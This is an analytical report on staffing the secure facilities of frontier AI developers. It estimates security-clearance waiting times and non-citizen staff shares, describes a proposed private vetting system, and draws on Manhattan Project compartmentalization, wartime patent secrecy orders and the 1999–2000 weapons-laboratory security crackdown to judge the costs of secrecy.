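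Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, but clearance rules do not, so a laboratory that screened only for export purposes would admit many people who could never get a clearance. Mint's *AI national security threat* reported that in October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in this position, a Saudi citizen and permanent resident, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. One accusation is not enough to tell whether non-citizens are a greater risk than citizens, but campaigners were already calling for closer scrutiny of foreign staff at AI companies when he was arrested.

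### How long clearances take

Official clearance times differ depending on whom they cover and whether they include the slowest cases. The main sources are the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, and figures that DCSA gave to a committee of contractors. ClearanceJobs published the DCSA figures in *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and in a later article on the latest times.

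| Cases | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, whole process, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| Contractors, whole process, all cases | Latest 2026 figures | 243 days | 197 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days |
| Investigation only, all cases | April–June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |

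The all-agency and investigation figures include some sensitive jobs that don't need a clearance but require the same depth of investigation.

An AI laboratory's employees would be contractors, so the 243 days, or eight months, is the best guide to an average case. Initiation takes 20 of those days, investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Hiring more investigators would therefore leave more than half of the wait unchanged. The 243 days can't be compared directly with the 227 days from late 2025, because DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases and now counts them all.

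If the fastest 90% of investigations average 67 days and all investigations average 82, the slowest 10% must average (82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1, or about 217 days. People in that group wait about seven months on average before adjudication begins. Those with relatives and past addresses abroad are probably more likely to be in this group, and an AI laboratory employs many such people.

Top Secret clearance times rose for several years before they fell. Czyz reported that in early 2025, agencies took 206 days to process the fastest 90% of cases, against a goal of 114, and that the average had risen since 2022. It reached 220 days that summer, then fell to 148 by early 2026. The Performance Accountability Council has since set a target of 75 days.

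The improvement may not last, because the backlog is growing again. DCSA cut its pending investigations by 56% between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). The backlog fell to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the summer. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a summer figure of over 152,000. That count probably includes about 27,000 investigations that follow up continuous vetting alerts, which would explain most of the difference.

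Older figures need even more caution. GAO checked the timeliness data seven agencies reported for the spring of 2024 and found that 86% of it was inaccurate, and a third was off by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that made the process look shorter than it was. Officials say they corrected the method starting in fiscal year 2025, so the 2025 and 2026 times should be more reliable. Some of the apparent slowdown since 2022 may come from the correction.

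About 80% of workers start on a preliminary decision before the full process ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only about half of agencies had supplied data for that figure. The preliminary decision rests on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. In the spring of 2026 it took an average of 24 days for the most sensitive tier. Permission to start a job doesn't always include access to secrets, and a laboratory that fears foreign intelligence services might hesitate to let someone into a room with its models before the checks are finished.

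People who already have a clearance can move much faster. Transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days. A laboratory could fill some posts with them, particularly in security and operations, but few of them have trained frontier models.

Applicants can also give up during the wait, and the council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have chosen not to work for the government because of the vetting. The Energy Department reports its own processing times to the same contractors' committee. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) describes modest gains in the department's adjudication times, though Top Secret cases still take longer than Secret ones.

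### Where AI researchers come from

How many people a citizenship rule would exclude depends on the share of non-citizens at frontier laboratories, which no laboratory publishes. The available statistics cover birthplace and education, not citizenship.

Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group could include a woman born in India who became an American citizen as a teenager, an American who took his doctorate at Oxford, and a Chinese citizen who studied at Stanford and works on a visa. Of these three, only the Chinese citizen is barred from holding a clearance.

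The non-citizen share of that group still can't be much more than 70%, because nearly all non-citizens were born abroad. It must be lower to the extent that the 70% includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied elsewhere. The figure also describes leading researchers, while a laboratory employs many engineers and other staff whose backgrounds may differ.

The think tank MacroPolo classifies researchers' origin by where they took their first degree. Just Security reports MacroPolo's finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had a first degree from China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also reports that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. That seems too high for a country with a large AI industry of its own, so the figure probably describes a narrower group. First degrees are also an unreliable guide to citizenship,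 because many people with Chinese degrees have become Americans and many Chinese citizens took their first degree elsewhere.

For planning purposes, 40% is a reasonable guess at the non-citizen share of a frontier research team. Anything from 20% to 60% would fit these figures and Thiergart's remark that the share is very large.

### A team of 1,000

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 research staff requires a Top Secret clearance for everyone who works in its protected rooms. Its 600 citizens all apply on the same day, nobody withdraws or fails, and the average case takes 243 days. If every case took exactly that long, none of the 600 could start work there until about eight months after applying.

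Real cases vary, so the estimate needs an assumption about the spread. A log-normal distribution is a common choice for waiting times, because it has many moderately quick cases and a few very slow ones. A spread parameter σ of 0.65 makes the slowest tenth of cases about 2.6 times as long as the average, which matches the investigation figures above. The median case then takes m = 243 × exp(−σ²/2), or about 197 days, and the share of applicants with a clearance after t days is

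Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the number of people who could start, rounded to the nearest ten, along with some variations.

| Assumptions | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Never, as non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, 40% non-citizens | 70 | 270 | 500 | 400 |
| Top Secret, 20% non-citizens | 90 | 360 | 660 | 200 |
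| Top Secret, 60% non-citizens | 50 | 180 | 330 | 600 |
| Secret, 40% non-citizens | 120 | 350 | 540 | 400 |
| Top Secret at the 75-day target, 40% non-citizens | 440 | 570 | 600 | 400 |

Processing time matters most in the first few months. If the government met its target, about six times as many people could start after three months. After a year, processing time makes little difference, and the citizenship rule limits the team to 600 people at any processing speed.

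With government clearances at current speeds, only about a quarter of the team in this example could start within six months, the SL5 Task Force's target for activating SL5. The laboratory would have to begin vetting people a year or more ahead, and it could not do so without a classified contract or a change in the law.

The distribution comes from investigations across the government, and the time the whole process takes for contractors may vary less. If so, fewer people would finish in the first six months and more by the end of the year. The example also leaves out refusals. If officials turned down 5% of the citizens, about 25 fewer people could start after twelve months.

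One laboratory would hardly affect the queue, since 600 new cases are about 0.5% of DCSA's backlog. The government could also put AI researchers at the front of the queue. That would help only the citizens, and the 400 noncitizens would be limited to work on the connected network.

### The private alternative

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a way to vet staff without government clearances. It assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the position has to protected models and the systems that secure them. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a form like the government's, and the laboratory checks it against sources a private company can lawfully use. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

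| Tier | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Private SF-86 and baseline checks, again every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Somewhat deeper | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper again | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and their references | Must notify the company of travel; accepts two-person approval for sensitive operations |
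| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The most thorough, again every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Monitoring also intensifies with each tier. At the lowest two it means periodic criminal record checks and account audits, and at SenL-5 the company closely watches how a person uses compartmented systems.

SenL-5 is also the tier that exempts people from the escort rule in Red Zones. A laboratory that followed the rule literally would have to vet most of its research staff as custodians or employ many escorts.

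Vetting everyone to that depth would take a large security team. If each check takes 40 hours, vetting 1,000 people would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 investigators working for a year. Repeating the checks every 13 months would keep about 20 of them busy permanently. To finish in three months, the laboratory would need nearly 90 at once. Investigators may be hard to recruit. The Straits Times reports that AI companies already compete for former intelligence officers and that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. It puts most salaries between $200,000 and $500,000, so 22 investigators would cost roughly $4 million to $11 million a year. A frontier developer could afford that, so recruitment would probably delay vetting more than the expense would.

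The draft doesn't estimate how long private vetting would take. It allows provisional access while checks are under way, with extra safeguards that a separate document describes. If a laboratory accepted this arrangement, most of the 1,000 could keep working during the transition, but the laboratory would face some risk from people it had not finished checking.

### What the SL5 Task Force has not settled

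The draft sets no citizenship requirement for the private system, which is the system's main attraction for a laboratory with many foreign staff. But the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists equivalent screening standards for non-US citizens and international offices among the unsolved problems. American court, credit and employment records go back decades for someone who grew up in Ohio but may cover only two years for someone who arrived from Shanghai. Investigators could ask for foreign records and references, but a determined intelligence service could supply false ones. Equivalent standards could mean applying the same checks to both people, which would reveal less about the second, or seeking the same confidence in both, which would require a longer and more intrusive investigation of foreign staff.

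Under American immigration law, employers generally can't refuse to hire permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A laboratory acting on its own therefore couldn't copy the clearance system's citizenship rule.

Privacy law is another open question. The task force asks whether the monitoring it proposes is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, which restrict how companies collect fingerprints and face scans. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California. An employer there that buys a background report from an outside investigator has to tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and provide a copy on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said in Senate testimony quoted by Just Security that these requirements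 can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A company can hardly show a suspected agent the evidence against him. Lyons was arguing for more freedom to screen, but the difficulty he describes is real. The right to a copy also protects honest employees from mistakes in their files that they would otherwise not see.

The SL5 Task Force also doesn't know whether private vetting can be good enough against the strongest intelligence services. A company can't search classified intelligence for an applicant's name. The task force's *Personnel Screening* page describes two routes still in development. One is a partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance, but it might need new legal authority. The other is the private tier system, which a laboratory could run alone but which would work much better if the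 government shared information.

A government partnership that used existing clearance rules would exclude the 400 non-citizen staff in the example. If the government instead only told the laboratory about known risks, the laboratory would still decide who gets access and could keep most of them.

A presidential memorandum from June 2026 directed defense and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by helping to vet staff. Just Security recommends using this help to keep foreign researchers employed. The government would hold the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would also ease the conflict with California law, since employees could not demand a copy of a file the company never had. But the company would have to act on advice it couldn't check, and a researcher it turned away might never learn why.

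## Did compartmentalization slow the Manhattan Project and other secret research?

A researcher who passes vetting may still learn very little about the project she joins. In the Manhattan Project, secrecy between teams almost certainly wasted work, and it endangered workers at least once. Nobody knows whether it delayed the atomic bomb, or by how much. The best measurements of how secrecy affects invention come from wartime patents, but they cover inventions kept secret from outsiders rather than from colleagues.

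### How compartmentalization was meant to work

Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, let each worker know only what the job required, according to the Nuclear Museum. Many workers didn't know they were making a bomb. A chemist purifying uranium might know what liquid she received, what to do to it and how pure it had to be, but not where it went next. If her procedure caused trouble for the next team, only someone above both teams could find out.

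Groves argued that under compartmentalization a spy in one team could steal only that team's part, and that people who heard nothing about other teams' problems would concentrate on their own. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) quotes a passage from Groves's memoir in which he wanted nothing in print that disclosed vital information or drew attention to any part of the project, because intelligence agencies learn so much by piecing together scraps of published information. An insider who hears about several teams' work can piece it together far more easily than a newspaper reader.

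The argument about focus suits production better than research. Plant managers can list what an operator needs to know, but not what a researcher looking for a new method needs to know, because the useful fact may come from a team whose work seems unrelated.

### Open discussion on a closed site

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, departed from Groves's rule. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular colloquia where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem, but the site was closed to outsiders. In *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1976) describes fences, censors who read the mail, and advice not to buy train tickets at Princeton's small station because that might attract attention. Inside, he argued freely with much more senior physicists. Niels Bohr sought him out because Feynman would tell him when an idea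 was bad.

Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman's team at Princeton sent him to Chicago to visit every group working on the nuclear chain reaction and learn its problem well enough to start work on it. At one stop he suggested a different approach, and the scientist he was talking to used it to solve in half an hour a problem that had taken up three months. One lucky visit can't show the average gain from sharing information, but a strict need-to-know rule would have prevented this one.

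Discussion inside Los Alamos also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Compartmentalization would probably have limited what he could learn.

### Szilard's list of delays

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the chain reaction since 1939, believed that secrecy between scientists had delayed the bomb. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, he listed five delays that he knew about personally.

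| Delay | Cause, in Szilard's account | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Americans failed to see that a small bomb could be made from uranium-235, the rarer type that splits easily. | From autumn 1940, the Columbia University groups studying fission and uranium separation could not exchange views freely. | Until mid-1941, when the British government pointed it out |
| A cheaper way to make uranium metal, using magnesium, came late. | Nobody told Szilard that another team had the starting material. | From 1941 to mid-1942 |
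| Theoretical work on setting off the bomb started late. | Officials withheld information from the physicist Edward Teller. | Not given |
| Scientists realized late how important it was to purify plutonium. | Szilard and Teller could not discuss it. | Six months |
| The centrifuge, a machine for separating uranium, fell behind. | Engineers at Westinghouse could not explain its importance to colleagues who controlled the facilities. | Not given |

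Szilard thought the largest loss was the methods that nobody invented, which he couldn't list. He called both industrial processes for separating uranium clumsy, and argued that better ones would probably exist if more scientists had known the basic facts. He wrote that nobody can tell in advance who will have the important idea, so the only safe course is to inform large groups.

He also explains in his notes how compartments can distort advice. Du Pont, the chemical company building the plutonium plant, asked the Chicago scientists separate questions. If it asked only for a safe distance between reactors, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. If it had shown them the whole problem, they would have weighed safety against materials and time, and recommended something very different. The plant needed 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railroad.

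Morale suffered too. Szilard suggested charting it by the number of office lights still on after dinner, and he wrote that by February 1944 the lights were out.

### How much of the delay was due to compartments?

Most of the dated cases in the table fall between 1940 and mid-1942, before Groves took charge, so they are better evidence about the secrecy of the earlier uranium committees than about Groves's system.

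Some barriers were based more on nationality than on tasks. In June 1940, officials dissolved an advisory committee because some of its members were not long-standing American citizens. Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, then withdrew from the work for about six months. Contracts that November barred Enrico Fermi and Szilard from learning about the centrifuge, although Szilard had already discussed ideas for it with the chemist who led the separation work. A laboratory that admits foreign researchers but gives them less information than their colleagues could discourage them in the same way.

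Szilard's best evidence is the comparison with Britain, because physicists in both countries faced the same question at the same time. He credits the British discovery to free discussion. But Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, found in March 1940 that a small bomb was possible, several months before the American restrictions began, so the Americans had also missed this while they could still talk freely. If the restrictions were the only remaining obstacle, they delayed the Americans by up to about nine months, from autumn 1940 to mid-1941.

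Those months may have mattered more than the others, because the whole program depended on the answer. Szilard says adequate funding began only in January 1942. The plutonium delay is harder to link to a later bomb. A late task delays a project only if other work is waiting for it, and the plant that would make plutonium in quantity wasn't due to start until June 1944. If the chemists had understood the need for purity six months earlier, they might have been ready sooner and waited longer for the plant.

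Szilard also blamed delays on poor management that had little to do with secrecy. He wrote that the project lost four months to an unsuitable engineering firm, and five more when a committee moved an experimental reactor to Tennessee. As he argued, scientists might have stopped some of these mistakes if they had been allowed to discuss them across projects. But the Army might still have overruled them.

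Szilard was not a neutral witness. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an Energy Department history, describes him as frustrated and something of a pariah, and reports that Groves suspected he might even be an enemy agent. He was also too pessimistic about some of the technology. He gave the main separation plant and the plutonium reactors each roughly even odds of working, and both worked. His account of the earlier delays may still be right, since he was present for most of them.

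Historians have provided context but no figure for any slowdown. According to RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 11*, Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, treats secrecy as a "regime" of ideas, activities and organizations that decide who knows what. Physics Today's review, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, summarizes his account of how scientists first censored their own fission research and then quickly came under the Army's formal rules. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein says scientists feared that secrecy would corrupt science but were also desperately afraid of what would happen if the information spread. He told D'Agostino (2021) that some secrets have real value, using Fuchs as his example, but doubted that all the small deletions in released documents do much to stop the spread of weapons.

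### What Feynman saw at Oak Ridge

Feynman tells two stories about people who did not know enough to do their jobs well. The first is about Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium-235. Los Alamos had sent the Oak Ridge staff instructions for measuring the purity of their product, but their measurements kept coming out wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, although the Army wanted to keep all information from Los Alamos in one place.

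At the plant Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The Army knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons are much more effective. In water, a reaction could start with less than a tenth as much uranium, and Feynman thought perhaps a hundredth. The reaction would have released enough radiation to kill people nearby.

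Feynman then toured the plant and found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of a wall between two rooms. Someone who followed a limit for his own room would have had no reason to look next door. Staff could make the plant safer with simple fixes, by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spreading the boxes out.

An officer wanted Richard Feynman to give the Oak Ridge staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that they could not follow the rules unless they understood them. He said Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety if the staff were not told. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The Oak Ridge engineers then formed groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

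This is the clearest case of harm because the staff lacked a specific fact, and not knowing it led directly to the danger. The Army also misjudged what the staff needed to know. A careful official could have told them about neutrons in water under Groves's rule, but only if he had known enough physics to see that it mattered.

### The computing group

The openness at Los Alamos didn't extend to everyone. The laboratory used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army assigned young men who had shown engineering ability in high school to run the machines, but didn't tell them what the calculations were for, so the numbers they punched and sorted meant nothing to them.

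The group completed three problems in nine months. Feynman took over, and Oppenheimer got permission from security for him to explain the work to the staff. Feynman recalls that they became excited, worked at night without supervision, improved the method and invented some of the programs. They then completed nine problems in three months.

That is nine times the earlier rate, but Feynman's own story suggests a smaller gain. He also quotes a colleague as saying that the group was producing nearly two problems a month, about six times the earlier rate. And the staff had begun to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colors. That alone could have doubled or tripled the output, which leaves a factor of between 2 and 4.5 for everything else.

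Other things had also changed. The previous supervisor had become absorbed in making one machine print mathematical tables and had stopped managing the group, and the staff now had more practice. But people who understood the calculation may have been quicker to think of running several problems at once, so the briefing could also account for some of that gain.

The most persuasive detail is how the group handled errors. Shortly before the first bomb test, it had about a month to finish one calculation. While Feynman was away for three days, the staff found a faster way to correct mistakes than recalculating the full deck of 50 cards. They had noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then spread slowly through the deck. So they recalculated about ten cards around the mistake and put the corrected cards back before the error had spread too far.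 Staff who didn't know what the numbers meant would have been much less likely to work this out.

Both stories are the recollections of one participant, who enjoyed telling them and published them about 30 years later. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he helped with safety at Oak Ridge and with the punched-card system, but gives no figures for the group's speed. His stories are good evidence that people work better when they know what their work is for, but they don't reliably show how much better.

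### Patents the government kept secret

Economists have also measured the effects of a different kind of secrecy, orders that stop inventors from disclosing their inventions. Congress authorized the US patent office to issue these orders in 1940. An inventor under an order couldn't tell anyone about the invention without permission or get a patent until the order ended. The penalty for breaking an order was later set at up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 orders that the office issued during the Second World War, which covered radar, cryptography, synthetic materials and other technologies. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted most of the orders still in force.

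Gross matched government lists of secret patent applications to nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after the war.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so later patents cited the secret ones more often, by about 2.6 citations compared with an average of 4.6. Because a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would be misleading, Gross compared secret patents that had stayed secret for different lengths of time. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941, but almost nothing by 1945. He also had a comparison group of 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

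According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which reports an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. The 1940 patents were secret the longest, and the 1945 patents for almost no time. Most citations at the time came from patent examiners, so they measure how much closely related invention followed, whether or not the later inventors had read the earlier patent. Gross concludes that the secrecy orders led to a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

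Companies with a high share of secret patents in a field were also more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was stronger for small companies and for those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks large companies would have reacted more if that were the main explanation.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, he searched Du Pont's catalogs for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. The catalogs included about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

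Secrecy did protect the information. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other publications until after the war.

The study measures what outsiders lose when they can't see an invention. Companies under secrecy orders could still use their own inventions internally, so the 13% isn't an estimate of how much slower an isolated laboratory's staff would work. If a frontier AI developer stopped publishing, other researchers would build less on its methods, and the developer would then have less outside work to learn from, though that loss would take years to appear.

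### Two official reviews

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, examined how secrecy affected military research. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Teller, from whom officials had withheld information in 1942. The task force concluded that the Pentagon could reduce the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90% (Defense Science Board, 1970). It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, but advised against counting on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital.

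The task force wanted research and most early development to be open, with secrecy beginning near the blueprint stage, when spending rises and a competitor could copy detailed drawings. It was more critical of compartmentalization than of classification in general. It thought "special access" limits, which restrict information to an approved list of people, were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs.

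As evidence, the Defense Science Board pointed out that America's lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after the government released wartime research in 1946, and that secrecy had not delayed the British or Chinese hydrogen bombs for long. The first example is weak, because electronics had many other reasons to grow after the war. The task force did not estimate how much time was lost or assess the financial cost of security. Its conclusions are the judgment of people who had worked inside the system for decades. Their experience deserves considerable weight, but most of them were scientists and likely to notice how secrecy hurt scientists.

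A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published the next major review in 1997. Its overview chapter, *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*, describes the commission as the first body Congress had set up in four decades to examine government secrecy. According to a statement on Unredacted, a website that argues for more openness, a central theme of the commission's report was that classification slows science by compartmenting information and stifling the scientific method. The commission knew the 1970 report and singled it out for proposing broader reforms than other reviews. The agreement between the two reports adds some weight to the judgment, but neither measured the delay.

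### What the bomb's success can't settle

The first bomb test took place in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over. The project had nearly unlimited money and priority, so it could have moved this fast even if compartmentalization slowed it down. The plutonium plant alone cost about $300 million, by Szilard's figure, and Feynman, still in his twenties, got a priority seat on a wartime flight. He recalls that his colleagues at Princeton stopped their own research and used the equipment for the new work.

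A project with the Manhattan Project's resources could hide a large loss from secrecy. If secrecy reduced each scientist's output by 20%, the project could make up for it by employing 25% more equally good scientists, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The bomb would be finished on the same date, so the schedule would not reveal the loss. A rich AI developer could do the same until it ran out of good people to hire.

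A fair test of whether compartmentalization slowed the Manhattan Project would need a second project with the same people and money but open discussion, and there wasn't one. Well-known successes are also an unrepresentative sample of secret projects, since one that failed slowly is less likely to become famous.

Feynman called the work at Los Alamos mostly engineering. If the Defense Science Board was right that secrecy does less harm close to production, the Manhattan Project's speed is more relevant to a developer scaling up a known training method than to one looking for a new method.

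### Keeping secrets from outsiders but not colleagues

Szilard wanted strict secrecy toward outsiders and open discussion among the key scientists. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, moved in that direction after the war. According to siginthistorian (2022), a blog on signals intelligence history, the agency's wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park had many compartments, while GCHQ kept far fewer and relied on vetting instead. Staff still couldn't demand to read another office's reports, and especially sensitive material had extra protection. The change suggests that people who had worked with strict compartments thought they could manage without most of them, though there is no published measure of its effect on output.

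| Case | Kept from outsiders? | Kept from colleagues? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia uranium groups, 1940–41 | Yes, though the staff worked at an ordinary university | Yes | Missed the small bomb, according to Szilard |
| Oak Ridge before the briefing | Yes | Yes | Dangerous handling of uranium |
| Los Alamos computing group after its briefing | Yes | Much less than before | Perhaps six to nine times the output, with several causes |
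| Inventions under patent secrecy orders | Yes | Not by the order itself | About 13% fewer citations after long secrecy |
| GCHQ after the war | Yes | Much less than at Bletchley Park | No figures |

In the cases where output or safety inside a project clearly suffered, people lacked information that colleagues already had. None of these cases shows how much staff lose when they can't reach the outside world, since wartime scientists had no internet. Evidence on search engines and AI assistants is a better guide to that.

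A small calculation illustrates how compartments can block ideas even when every team works well. Suppose a laboratory has k compartments of equal size, and an idea depends on two facts, each known to one researcher chosen at random. If a fraction q of the staff can see everything, the probability that one of the two can put the facts together is

1 − (1 − q)²(1 − 1/k)

If staff are divided equally among ten compartments and nobody is cleared for all of them, two randomly chosen people have a 10% chance of being allowed to combine what they know. Clearing 5% of the staff for everything raises that to 19%. If an idea needs facts from three people and nobody is cleared for everything, the chance is only 1%. Real compartments do less damage, because managers usually group related work together and most daily tasks need nothing from other teams. But the facts behind the small bomb were split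 between two groups at the same university, and nobody in either group put them together.

Under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 5 rule of one compartment per person, q would be close to zero. A laboratory could instead isolate its whole staff together and let them talk freely with one another, as Los Alamos did with its scientists. It would then have to rely more on vetting, because a spy like Fuchs could learn much more.

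Compartments also fail when they make ordinary work tedious. After the war, the man who decided which Los Alamos documents could be declassified grew tired of going back and forth to the guarded library, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. While waiting for him there, Feynman guessed that the combination to one cabinet was 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant e, and found that it opened all nine.

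## Does tighter security drive scientists away?

The US nuclear weapons laboratories tightened security sharply in 1999 and 2000. Official reviews consistently found that morale suffered and recruiting became harder, but the few published figures don't show a mass departure. The clearest losses were among computer scientists, who could earn more elsewhere, and among Asian and Asian American recruits, many of whom were angry about how the government had treated one of the laboratories' scientists. AI researchers can change employers more easily than weapons designers, so if only one developer isolated its staff, it would probably lose more people than if all developers did.

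### What changed in 1999 and 2000

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born weapons scientist, lost his job at Los Alamos in 1999 because investigators suspected him of spying for China. He then spent nine months in solitary confinement, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. The government never charged him with espionage and dropped all but one of its 59 charges of mishandling weapons data.

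In May 2000, while Lee was in jail, two hard drives holding nuclear weapons information went missing at the same laboratory. They belonged to an emergency team that disables terrorists' nuclear devices. They turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area investigators had already searched twice.

The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, responded with new security measures at all its sites, including those that did no classified work. Under its "zero tolerance" policy, staff feared that a small mistake could lead to prosecution. The department also required advance screening of foreign visitors, even for unclassified visits. Congress required lie detector tests for about 5,000 more weapons laboratory employees, according to AIP's *Report Finds Declining Morale at Nuclear Weapons Lab* (2000). But the House rejected an attempt to ban foreign scientists from unclassified projects,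 the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

Tighter security at Los Alamos affected physicist Joe Thompson even though his research was unclassified. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*, one of his foreign scientists left because he no longer felt comfortable there. Thompson also had to withdraw a job offer to a postdoctoral candidate he had spent almost a year recruiting, and his project with Russian scientists went on hold indefinitely.

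### What the reviews found

The government asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker, a Republican, and Lee Hamilton, a Democrat, to review the hard-drive case. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) wrote that its most worrying known consequence was a "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of Los Alamos. They relied on dozens of interviews, a questionnaire and site visits, which are better for finding out whether staff are angry than for measuring lost output. They attributed part of the damage to the Lee case and a recent fire at the laboratory rather than to security rules.

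Baker and Hamilton wanted the department to drop zero tolerance for the sake of security itself. If employees think that reporting a lapse could send them to prison, they will stop reporting them, and managers will learn about problems later or never.

In October 2000 the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, to lead a larger review by the 19-member Commission on Science and Security. The commission concluded in 2002 that the department's policies put both its security and its science at risk. None of the scientists it met thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and none of the security officers thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. They disagreed about what needed protection, how much, and by what means.

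Hamre's *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) described the breakdown. Security staff thought they could not trust scientists without detailed rules, and scientists thought the rules were more for demonstrating compliance than for protecting secrets. Hamre compared the department's sensitive work to a few islands in an ocean of open research, and wanted it to protect that work well instead of trying to protect everything and doing it badly. He had spent his career in national security, so he had no obvious reason to side with the scientists.

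His commission recommended using polygraphs mainly to investigate particular cases and only sparingly to screen staff. It also wanted to give laboratory directors some discretion over screening foreign visitors and to redefine zero tolerance so that it left room for judgment. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations.

The executive summary of the commission's report gives no figures for hiring or departures. According to the summary, the department spent money on security without considering the harm the measures did to science, which may be why the figures are missing.

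### Who turned the laboratories down

A Los Alamos spokesman gave the most specific account of recruiting. In The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, he said that the number and quality of applicants had held up, but that more people were turning down offers. He said that Asians' and Asian Americans' acceptances of the most desirable posts had "virtually dried up", but he gave no counts.

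If applications hold steady while acceptances fall, a laboratory may be losing its strongest candidates first, because they are the most likely to have other offers. An AI developer that tracked only applications after moving its staff to isolated compute environments could miss this loss for a year or more.

In early 2000, two academic organizations urged Asian American scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories, in protest at the treatment of Wen Ho Lee. A Los Alamos manager said the boycott had greatly reduced the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News. The three weapons laboratories eventually offered to change their hiring and promotion practices to end the boycott.

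An AI developer could provoke a similar reaction without any rule about nationality. If it mishandled one investigation of a Chinese-born employee, other foreign-born researchers would judge its whole security program by that case. Many of them would have offers from other laboratories.

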